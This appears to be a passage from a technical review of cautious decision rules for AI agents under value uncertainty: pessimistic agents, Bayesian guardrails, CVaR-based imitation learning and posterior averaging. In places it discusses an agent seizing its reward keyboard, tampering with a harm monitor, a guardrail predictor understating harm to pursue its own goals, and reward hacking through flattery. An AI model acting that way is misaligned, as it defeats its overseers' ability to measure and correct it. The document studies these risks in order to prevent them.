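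The theorems' main assumption is that the true world-model is in the agent's set and has a positive prior probability. They also assume the same of the mentor's actual policy, and that real rewards stay above some fixed positive amount. Then, for any β below 1, with probability 1 the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Both results are about the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. They note that bounds on total regret are impossible in environments this general, because some contain traps.

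### Why the agent respects precedent

According to their main safety theorem, for any event E of a suitable kind, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause E.

The proof uses a false hypothesis, μ_E, which agrees with the true world-model, μ, until an event E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value, c_E.

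The truth rarely loses much probability under Bayesian updating. The chance that its posterior ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k. So μ_E probably keeps some minimum probability too. The world-models outside the kept set have less than 1 − β between them, so if β is close enough to 1, μ_E must be inside. Any policy that immediately causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will prefer any policy with a positive value, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor. With w(μ) as the prior probability of the truth, the result is

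$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

This works only if the agent's set contains μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and by restricting E to events that a program could detect within similar limits. Designers therefore need to know roughly how hard it is for a computer to recognize the catastrophe, but they don't have to define it.

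A useful guarantee can require β to be very close to 1. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. With β = 0.95, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. A 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make the truth much more probable before the agent takes over. In this example, that could raise w(μ) by at most a factor of 100, since w(μ) cannot exceed 1, and a 99% guarantee would still require β to be at least 0.99999. Such experience cannot raise c_E, because μ and μ_E predict the same observations.

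The theorem covers, for example, the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take, provided a program within the limits can detect it. The probability that this ever happens goes to zero as β approaches 1. The agent still does more than imitate the mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor picks by tossing a fair coin, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

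Cohen and Hutter give an informal argument that bears more directly on uncertain values. Suppose people in Oxford reward an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. The reward might depend on how satisfied those people are, or on which keys are pressed. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which hypothesis is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses assigns seizing the keyboard a value no higher than it would have under the satisfaction hypothesis, which is presumably low. They offer this as motivation and do not claim that it settles the matter.

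### When the majority outvotes the correct theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same approach for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others' estimates can outweigh that member's.

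Suppose nine of a committee's ten members put the probability of harm at 1%, and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10% lets the action through. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks it, and that estimate cannot be too low because the committee includes the member who is right.

Real theories are not equally plausible, and the paper allows for this in more than one way. When the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. It then uses that theory's prediction without multiplying it by the posterior. If the true theory has a positive prior and all the theories are distinct, then after some point this prediction is never below the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory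 eventually has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a higher product only by predicting a higher probability of harm.

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are rarely independent. For this general case, Bengio and his co-authors prove a bound that multiplies each theory's predicted probability of harm by that theory's posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the largest of these products divided by the product of δ and the true theory's prior. The bound is often useless because it can exceed 1. If δ is 0.05 and the true theory's prior is 0.01, a theory with posterior 0.01 that predicts harm with probability 0.1 raises the bound to at least 2.

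The bound that they recommend uses a cutoff, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had introduced for another purpose. Rank the theories by posterior probability and choose a number κ between 0 and 1. Keep theory i if

$$p_i\;\ge\;\kappa\sum_{j\,\text{ranked at or above}\,i}p_j$$

With κ = 0.1, H1, H2 and H3 are again kept in the running example. H3 passes because its posterior of 0.11 is more than 0.1 × 0.96, and H4 fails because its posterior of 0.03 is less than 0.1 × 0.99. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any kept theory as its bound. A theory's posterior affects this bound only by determining whether the theory is kept.

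If κ is less than δ times the prior probability of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth stays in the set at every step. While it does, the estimate is high enough for every action in every situation. This is the floor guarantee applied to harm instead of value. Bengio and colleagues consider it much stronger than the weighted bound, but concede that it is harder to compute, because finding which theories pass the cutoff is harder than approximating the posterior.

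The theories can differ on what counts as harm as well as on facts. Under one theory, harm may occur when people get hurt, and under another, when the monitoring system records an injury. While the monitoring works, both make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. A small enough κ will probably keep both in the set. If tampering with the monitor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

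### Severe caution and the choice of cutoff

The obvious objection is that such an agent may hardly do anything. The theorem about precedent covers any unprecedented event within the computing limits, so it applies to a new cure as much as to a new catastrophe. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen admits not knowing how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. A commenter there remarks that this kind of conservative "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance".

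The one experiment in the 2024 guardrail paper, a toy problem, supports this. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on ten unknown yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion kills the agent and ends the game. With a low κ, the guardrail based on the cutoff rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. With a high κ, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the posterior instead of using the worst case, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The theorem gives a 95% guarantee here only if κ is below about 0.00005.

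The rule's choice also depends on the threshold κ. In the running example, the agent chooses Moderate when κ is 0.02. Lowering κ to 0.01 admits H5, and the agent switches to Cautious. How finely the designers divide the hypotheses also affects which ones are admitted.

Cohen and Hutter reply formally to the charge of excessive caution that the agent will match its mentor in the long run at any level of pessimism (β) below 1. They also give an informal reason to expect it to do better. An agent with β = 0.99 should act on any regularity that its evidence makes 99% certain, and they think humans very often miss such regularities. This seems plausible, but it defends an agent with β = 0.99, while the guarantee about catastrophes may require a β of 0.99999 or more. Cohen's post narrows this gap by suggesting that the argument about the keyboard needs a much lower β than the theorem does.

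Under the theorems, someone who accepts a failure probability of δ should set the cutoff κ below δ times the prior probability of the truth. Nobody knows that prior probability, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda advise estimating it and setting the cutoff a few orders of magnitude below the estimate.

Another objection is that the truth may have a prior probability of zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum draft about the guardrail paper, argues that checking that the set of theories contains an adequate account of the world is much the same task as establishing safety. The guarantee does fail without that assumption. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the data are independent, the posterior will still concentrate on whichever available theories are closest to the truth. But the theory whose overall predictions are closest may still be wrong about harm. The proofs also need a countable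 set of hypotheses. If the price of a hectare of wetland could be any real number, with probability spread smoothly over a range, each exact price would have a prior of zero, and the designers would have to use a grid of prices instead.

### What later work has changed

Later versions of the pessimistic agent ask for help more directly. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper tries to imitate a human demonstrator and keeps a set of models of how that person acts. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the demonstrator what to do. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability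 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

If the true model is in the set, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A stronger result also replaces the earlier limit on the probability of asking for help, showing that the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum over all time. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models and a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help in roughly 490 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of twenty runs. So a very inclusive set need not paralyse an agent if evidence quickly rules out most of its members, though here every candidate model had the same simple form as the true one.

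Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, used the pessimistic imitator to train reward-seeking agents. The usual penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy, typically a model that predicts human behaviour. A Bayesian predictor averages over its hypotheses and must leave some probability on actions that no human would take, because it can't rule them out. The agent can seek out those actions with little penalty. With the pessimistic imitator as the reference, an action that the demonstrator would never take has zero probability and an infinite penalty, provided the true model is in the set. More generally, any policy that stays within a given distance of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. However, there may be no policy close enough, in which case the agent has to stop and ask.

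Computation remains the main obstacle. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, concluded that both the reward-seeking agent and the imitator need more efficient ways to quantify uncertainty. The following year, Cohen and colleagues still had no practical approximation of the imitator to test. They thought a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set. But where catastrophe was possible, they were reluctant to endorse this unless they had a strong argument that the group covered every relevant part of the posterior.

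Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider the possibility that the predictor behind a guardrail develops goals of its own and understates harm to pursue them. They propose training it only to approximate posterior probabilities, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue informally that this product is small.

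The safety standards also differ: the 2024 bound limits the probability of harm under the true theory, whereas the 2026 result measures danger using the posterior. The authors leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, including in the case where the committee member is right but outvoted.

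## The case for reweighting the posterior instead

An agent with a credible set uses its posterior only to decide which hypotheses to keep. Suppose that in the running example H4 had a probability of 0.01 and H5 had 0.03, instead of the other way round. A loss of 1000 from Bold would be three times as probable, and Bold's CVaR would fall from −226 to −606. The 95% credible set would still be {H1, H2, H3}, and Bold's floor would still be 20. Defenders of the hard rule count this insensitivity as a merit, since the exact probabilities may be wrong, while defenders of soft reweighting think it wastes evidence.

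Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, argue for reweighting when the uncertainty is about facts, such as how a particular patient will respond to treatment. They object that a worst case over a set of models does not depend on how probable each model is, so it is typically too conservative. With a coherent risk measure such as CVaR, the degree of caution depends on the probabilities, and designers can adjust it. In answer to the worry that the probabilities may be wrong, they argue that only one model is true, so a belief that spreads probability over several is always partly wrong, and that letting an adversary shift the belief within limits guards against this error.

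Brown and colleagues object that VaR ignores how bad outcomes get in the tail, where rare catastrophes lie. A credible set also ignores this. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing expected utility often obscures improbable, high-stakes harms.

Soft rules are also supposed to avoid both recklessness and paralysis. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that meets an unknown object in the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but a mistake by the robot would do much less harm. They wanted one method that designers could adjust for either case. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* that hard sets are difficult to size, because a large set can produce a policy that does poorly everywhere and a small one can leave out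 the real environment. Their method combines the two rules by taking CVaR inside a set, with every member equally probable.

Tunability is not unique to CVaR, though, because a designer can also adjust the share of the posterior that a credible set must hold.

### Why CVaR is easier to optimize than VaR

Brown and colleagues also preferred CVaR because it is much easier to optimize than VaR. Take the earlier pair of actions that each lose 100 under a different hypothesis with probability 0.03, and suppose the agent can do each of them half the time. This mixture loses 50 under either hypothesis, and the two hypotheses have a combined probability of 0.06, so its VaR at the 5% level is −50, although each action alone has a VaR of 0. A search that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck when optimizing VaR, because the route from one good policy to a better one may pass through worse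 ones. CVaR avoids this problem because a mixture's CVaR is never below the corresponding average of the separate CVaRs. In this example, CVaR is −60 for each action and −50 for the mixture.

An agent that maximizes VaR has to choose which hypotheses to ignore. With a hundred equally probable hypotheses and a 5% tail, it can ignore any five, and there are about 75 million ways to choose them. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a proof by Delage and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known.

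According to the same survey, efficient methods do exist when the prior over rewards is Gaussian. Each policy's value is then Gaussian too. Its VaR at the 5% level is its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, and its CVaR is its mean minus 2.063 standard deviations, so maximizing CVaR at 5% is the same as maximizing VaR at about 2%. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, optimize VaR when the uncertainty is about chance outcomes instead of rewards. An inner layer finds the policy least likely to fall below a given target, and an outer layer adjusts the target.

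None of this counts against a credible set that the agent fixes in advance. To maximize the lowest score over such a set, the agent finds the highest number t such that some policy scores at least t under every hypothesis in the set. When value is linear in the quantities the agent controls, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The 75 million choices arise only if the set may change with the policy, as it does under VaR.

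### From demonstrations to a cautious policy

Brown and colleagues called their method Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL). It needs a posterior over reward functions, which can come from watching someone perform a task. The technique they used for this, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\,cQ(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,cQ(s,b)}}$$

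Here Q(s, a) is the total reward, under a given hypothesis, from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The constant c, which Brown and colleagues set to 10, measures how reliable the demonstrator is. With that setting, a demonstrator choosing between two actions takes the better one with probability 0.73 if their values differ by 0.1, and 0.993 if they differ by 0.5. A hypothesis becomes more probable if the demonstrated actions have high values under it. A sampling procedure then draws many hypotheses from the posterior.

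Each hypothesis is a vector of weights on state features, and Brown and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length. That gives the hypotheses a common unit, but only by convention.

To choose a policy, BROIL works with occupancies. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. If r_i lists the rewards under hypothesis i, the policy's value under that hypothesis is r_i · u, the sum of each reward times its occupancy. The occupancies must be consistent with how the environment works. For every state, total visits must equal the probability d(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

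$$\sum_a u(s,a)=d(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

These constraints are linear in u, and so is the value under each hypothesis. The target formula for CVaR then turns the whole problem into one linear program. With λ as the weight on expected return, the agent solves

$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\lambda\sum_i p_i\,(r_i\cdot u)+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge\sigma-r_i\cdot u,\;\;z_i\ge 0$$

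together with the occupancy constraints and u ≥ 0. At the optimum, z_i is the amount by which the policy falls short of the target σ under hypothesis i. (Brown and colleagues write α for what is 1 − α here, so their 0.95 means a 5% tail.) Dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the probability of taking action a there, so the resulting policy may be random. Once it had the posterior, BROIL took about two minutes on a laptop to find a policy for a grid with 3,600 states.

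The linear program requires that the hypotheses differ only in their rewards. If they also differed in how the environment responds to actions, a policy would have a different occupancy under each, and no single u would describe it. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that choosing a fixed policy in that case is NP-hard even for the expected value. CVaR's computational advantage therefore applies only when the values are uncertain but the environment's response to actions is known.

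The weight λ lets the designer balance caution against average performance. At λ = 1 the agent maximizes expected return, and at λ = 0 it maximizes CVaR. Brown and colleagues included the average because an agent that attends only to improbable disasters can behave absurdly, like a driverless car that never merges onto a busy highway. In the running example with a 5% tail, the agent chooses Cautious when λ is below about 0.09, Bold when it is above about 0.93, and Moderate in between.

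A second version of BROIL scores each policy by how much better it does than the demonstrator under each hypothesis. If the demonstrator chose Moderate, Bold's relative scores are 40, 30, −20, −80 and −900 under H1 to H5, and Cautious's are −50, −40, −30, −20 and 110. At the 5% level, the CVaR is −232 for Bold, −50 for Cautious and 0 for Moderate, so Moderate now has the highest CVaR, whereas Cautious had the highest on absolute scores. Adding a constant to all the scores under one hypothesis no longer affects the result, because the demonstrator's score shifts by the same amount.

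Comparing the agent with the demonstrator also changes which uncertainties the agent guards against. If both encounter a feature equally often, uncertainty about that feature's weight cancels out. The agent takes a risk when it departs from the demonstration in ways whose value it doesn't know, but it can still do better than the demonstrator where the posterior is narrow.

### What the 2020 experiments compared

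Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems. In the first, a factory decides whether to replace a machine's parts or do nothing as the machine ages through four states. The agent had no demonstrations, only a prior in which doing nothing had a low average cost but a risk of very high costs that grew with age. It planned with 2,000 sampled reward functions and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. At λ = 1 it never replaced parts, while at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate values gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR.

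The second problem was a grid of white and red cells with an exit in one corner. A single demonstration passed only through white cells, which suggested that red was worse than white but not how much worse. It also didn't show what to do in the top right, where the shortest way out led through red. The agent had 2,000 hypotheses from the posterior. When it maximized expected return, it took the shortcut through red. When it maximized the CVaR of its advantage over the demonstrator, with a 5% tail, it avoided red completely.

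Which path is cautious depends on how the agent measures return. The agent that maximized the CVaR of its absolute return also crossed a red cell, because some hypotheses penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, which made a long detour through white risky too.

Brown and colleagues compared these policies with two older methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for risk, produced a policy that sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), which plans for the worst case, always avoided red, but its policy was so random that it was often slow to leave. BROIL's regret version did better than both methods, on average and in the tail.

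BROIL could hardly have lost that comparison, though. To avoid committing to one true reward function, Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior samples BROIL had used to choose its own. They also used the two measures BROIL maximizes, so for any λ, no policy can get a higher blend of those measures than the one BROIL finds. The test therefore shows how the methods behave, but not whether BROIL does better when the posterior is misleading.

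LPAL was also an extreme opponent. In the version that Brown and colleagues implemented, the adversary can choose any feature weights, positive or negative, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let m_j be how often the agent encounters feature j, with discounting, and e_j how often the demonstrator does. The agent's worst case relative to the demonstrator is then

$$\min_{w}\sum_j w_j(m_j-e_j)=-\max_j|m_j-e_j|$$

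The adversary finds the feature on which the agent and the demonstrator differ most and penalizes the difference in either direction. The agent can never score above zero, and it does best by copying the demonstrator's feature totals exactly. LPAL's original version avoided this by assuming that designers already know which features are good. Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption because they wanted to learn which features are good from the demonstrations, but LPAL could not learn this because it does not use the likelihood of each hypothesis. They acknowledge that LPAL's adversary can choose a reward function that completely contradicts the demonstrations. A credible set drawn from the posterior would have excluded most such functions.

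### The policy-gradient version

BROIL's linear program needs a list of states and a known model of the environment. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method they called PG-BROIL. It repeats four steps:

- run the current policy and record what happens;
- score the recordings under every hypothesis;
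- find the hypotheses under which the policy does worst;
- adjust the policy to raise its score, with extra weight on those hypotheses.

With λ = 0.8 and a 5% tail, each hypothesis in the tail gets a weight of 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 times its posterior probability, and every other hypothesis gets 0.8 times its posterior probability.

In the TrashBot test of PG-BROIL, a simulated robot had to collect pieces of trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. It learned from only three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations. Many reward functions fitted these comparisons, because being in the white area was correlated with the preferred behaviour but was not the reason it was preferred. The main baseline, Bayesian REX, infers a posterior from such comparisons and then maximizes the average reward. PG-BROIL used the same kind of posterior. Over ten random seeds, PG-BROIL's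 robot collected 8.4 pieces of trash per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area, compared with 1.6 pieces and 1.2 steps for Bayesian REX. None of the four other methods collected more than 3.4 pieces.

Guarding against bad hypotheses made the robot more active here. The average reward function valued being in the white area about as much as collecting trash, so the robot could score well by loitering there. Some hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so loitering scored badly under them. Counting those hypotheses more heavily led the robot to collect trash.

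This evidence is better than the grid test because it measures the intended task, but Javed and colleagues report the result for whichever λ worked best. An agent that doesn't know the true reward function could not have chosen λ that way. The best value also varied between tests, from 0.8 for TrashBot to 0.3 for an Atari boxing game. In a further comparison in their appendix, PG-BROIL's robot collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area. Training difficulties may also explain some of the gap. Another method learned a reward function that strongly favoured trash, yet its robot collected only 2.6 pieces, apparently because training settled on staying in the white area.

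In the boxing game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, and no other method scored above 1.7. In a robot arm test, it spent 1.7 steps per episode in a region of unknown value, compared with 13.5 for Bayesian REX. The two methods spent about the same amount of time at the target. Both tests used only three seeds.

The TrashBot result does little to distinguish CVaR from a hard minimum. The posterior consisted of 20 equally weighted samples, and the tail was 5%. The density cap therefore let the adversary put all its weight on one sample, so CVaR was the lowest score among the 20. An agent that blended the average with a hard worst case over the same samples would have had the same objective. The same is true of three other tests, in which Javed and colleagues wrote the prior by hand and every hypothesis had a probability of at least α. These tests support mixing an average with a worst case,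 but they don't show that the worst case should be soft.

Javed and colleagues got similar results when they replaced CVaR with a rule that multiplies each hypothesis's probability by an amount that grows exponentially as its score falls, then rescales the probabilities. With CVaR, tail levels of 20% or more gave the same behaviour as maximizing the average, and training could become unstable when λ was close to zero. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower average and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

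### Risk-averse reward learning since 2025

BROIL took the posterior as given, and Brown and colleagues said that the computation needed to obtain one was a limitation on complex tasks. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) reduced that computation with QVIRL, the method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. QVIRL learns an approximate distribution over the values of actions and derives the distribution over rewards from it, so it does not have to solve the planning problem again for each hypothesis. It can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, though the researchers tested risk-averse policies only on small grids.

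Those tests used 100 random grids, each with five short demonstrations. For each of three posteriors, Bajgar and colleagues compared the policy that maximizes the average with the policy that maximizes CVaR at the 10% level. One posterior was nearly exact, one came from QVIRL, and one from AVRIL, an earlier, overconfident method whose nominal 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns use the nearly exact posterior for every policy.

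| Posterior and objective | Return under true reward | Average over posterior | Average over worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Nearly exact, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With a nearly exact posterior, CVaR gained 2.2 points in the tail, about the size of the standard errors, and made almost no difference under the true reward. With QVIRL's posterior, it gained less than a point in the tail and lost about 17 points on average. The large gains came with AVRIL, whose posterior was poor. This fits Sharma and colleagues' view of CVaR as protection against wrong beliefs. But even with CVaR, the AVRIL policy did far worse than a policy that maximized the average under a good posterior.

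Language-model researchers have also adopted CVaR, but mostly to handle variation in a model's responses rather than uncertainty about values. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the returns assigned by one existing reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the approach as improving the worst fraction of a model's responses. This protects against an occasional bad answer, provided that the reward model gives it a low score. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, flattering answers never enter the worst fraction.

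An agent needs several candidate reward models to guard against a wrong one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments from 2024 that combined several reward models by taking their average, taking their minimum, or penalizing disagreement. The more conservative combinations substantially reduced the damage from optimizing a flawed proxy, especially when the training labels were noisy. But developers often build such models from the same base, so the models can share errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging over more and more models with a shared bias leads to the policy optimal for the biased average. Reweighting cannot remove an error that every model makes to the same degree, because every weighting contains it.

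Other recent methods estimate how uncertain each response's score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses calibrated uncertainty estimates to adjust how much each response influences training, and reports less exploitation of the reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tries to reduce the probability of doing worse than a reference policy, and mentions CVaR as an alternative but does not test it. Its method depends on reasonably accurate variance estimates, which are not easy to get. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared methods for estimating reward uncertainty and found that the best one varied from case to case.

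Newer hard rules are less extreme than LPAL. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep only the reward functions consistent with the feedback, such as those under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, and minimize the worst loss over that set. If even the smallest achievable worst loss is too large, they recommend collecting more feedback where possible. They use a hard worst case because they assume no probability distribution over rewards. That reason does not apply to an agent with a posterior it trusts.

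*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the worst case over reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. It tests correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 in each environment, so its hard set can be tuned much like BROIL's λ. Its main worst-case measure has to exclude situations missing from the reference data, because otherwise every policy that reached one would look equally bad. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Javed and colleagues compared their methods with a hard set that was consistent with the feedback or tuned to the task, so their results show an advantage over LPAL's extreme worst case but not over hard rules in general.

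## The case for the posterior average, and what happens when the posterior is wrong

Hard and soft rules both add caution to a posterior, which some researchers think is a mistake. They think a posterior that includes all the relevant uncertainty already makes the agent as cautious as it should be, and that an agent that seems to need a worst case has left something out of its beliefs.

The optimizer's curse illustrates the case for using the posterior average. Suppose the true values of three options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 1.20. An agent that knows both distributions halves every estimate, because half the variance in the estimates is error. On average, it therefore expects about 0.60 from the top option,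 which matches that option's average true value. The *AISC team report* derives the general result that choosing the option with the highest posterior average introduces no bias if the true values follow the agent's posterior.

Such an agent can even turn down the options with the highest proxy scores. In one of the report's examples, some options have larger errors than others, and the agent cannot tell which. A very high score is then probably due to a large error, so even without considering the worst case, the agent expects more value from an option with a moderately high score.

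Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, has defended the posterior average with a simpler case. A robot can stand on a left square or a right square, with a middle square between them. One hypothesis gives a point for every turn on the left, the other for every turn on the right, and their probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9%. The robot maximizes the average by going left and staying there forever, which looks wrong when the probabilities are so close. An agent that planned for the worst case would go back and forth, using up some turns in the middle, where neither hypothesis gives a point. But suppose each hypothesis had an equal chance of turning out to be the more probable one. If the robot committed to the more probable hypothesis, each square would get half the turns on average. If it went back and forth, each would get less than half.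 So before learning which hypothesis is more probable, even someone who cared only about the right square would want the robot to commit.

Armstrong concludes that people distrust this behaviour because they know things about their values that the example leaves out. One is that returns diminish, so twice as much friendship with no fun is worse than some of each. If the robot's hypotheses include even slowly diminishing returns, and it discounts the future a little, it keeps going back to both squares while still maximizing the average. Armstrong's other conditions are that the agent averages over hypotheses instead of picking the most probable one, that their scales are comparable, and that the true value function is among them and not unduly improbable. Armstrong expects the last to be the hardest to meet, because a prior that favours simple functions will give the true one a lower probability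 if it is complicated.

### A weighted sum against a minimum

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, also by Armstrong, compares the average with a minimum. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize it.) The agent knows all the variables that might matter, but not which of them do. There are three kinds:

- N₁ variables may be valuable, and n₁ of them really are. Their levels simply add up.
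- N₂ variables may be necessary, and n₂ of them really are. If any of those falls to zero or below, all the value from the first kind disappears.
- N₃ variables may be disastrous when negative, and n₃ of them really are. Each costs e⁻ᵛ at level v, which grows very fast as v falls.

A hypothesis σ selects the variables of each kind that matter, as sets σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃. With H(v) equal to 1 when v is positive and 0 otherwise, it scores an outcome as

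$$U_\sigma=\Big(\sum_{v\in\sigma_1}v\Big)\prod_{v\in\sigma_2}H(v)\;-\sum_{v\in\sigma_3}e^{-v}$$

All the selections are equally probable. One agent maximizes the average of these scores and the other maximizes the lowest.

Suppose first that two out of four valuable variables matter. Levels of 30, 20, 2 and 2 give an average total of 27 over the possible pairs and a minimum of 4. Levels of 7 each give 14 for every pair, so the agent that maximizes the minimum prefers them and gives up 13 points on average. Armstrong sees no reason for this, since the variables trade off linearly by assumption. A variable whose low levels were especially bad would also belong in another category.

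The two agents differ more over the necessary variables. Suppose only one of ten candidates is necessary. Losing one of the ten multiplies the average value from the valuable variables by 0.9, so the averaging agent accepts the loss if that value rises by more than a ninth, while the agent that maximizes the minimum never accepts it. Armstrong thinks the averaging agent is usually right, and gives the example of a trillion trillion candidates of which only one is necessary. Maximizing the minimum can also make an agent reckless. If one candidate is already negative, the valuable variables count for nothing under the worst hypothesis, so the agent will sacrifice almost all of them for a tiny chance of restoring that candidate.

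The two agents behave most similarly when avoiding disasters. If one in a hundred candidates is real, the averaging agent gives the penalty a hundredth of the weight that the other agent does. But the penalty is exponential, so a factor of a hundred is equivalent to a change of only about 4.6 in the variable's level, and both agents work hard to avoid very negative levels.

The average is cautious here because the hypotheses contain steep losses. In the running example, Bold loses 1000 under H5, and the averaging agent still chooses it. It would switch to Moderate if the loss were more than 2,790. On Armstrong's view, a designer who finds the choice of Bold alarming should ask whether −1000 and 0.01 are the right numbers before changing the rule. More generally, the designer can build any good reason for using a minimum into the hypotheses or their probabilities, where the agent can weigh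 it against other things. Armstrong says this argument is "not fully proven", and concedes that people may be so bad at specifying trade-offs that the cruder minimum is safer in practice.

A reader of *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* objected that an opponent might choose which variables matter. Suppose an enemy has one landmine for two roads and can work out how the driver chooses between them. A driver who always takes the same road will hit the mine, while one who tosses a coin will hit it half the time. To find the coin-toss strategy, the driver has to consider the worst distribution of mines, as a worst-case rule does. But the argument requires an enemy, and nobody chooses human values to defeat an agent.

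### What the argument takes for granted

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski doubts that the average solves the problem. A weighted average of slightly wrong functions is itself slightly wrong, so if optimizing one such function hard is dangerous, optimizing the average may be too. The average gives the agent a weak reason to hedge, but the agent will still accept a terrible outcome under one hypothesis for a moderate gain under many others.

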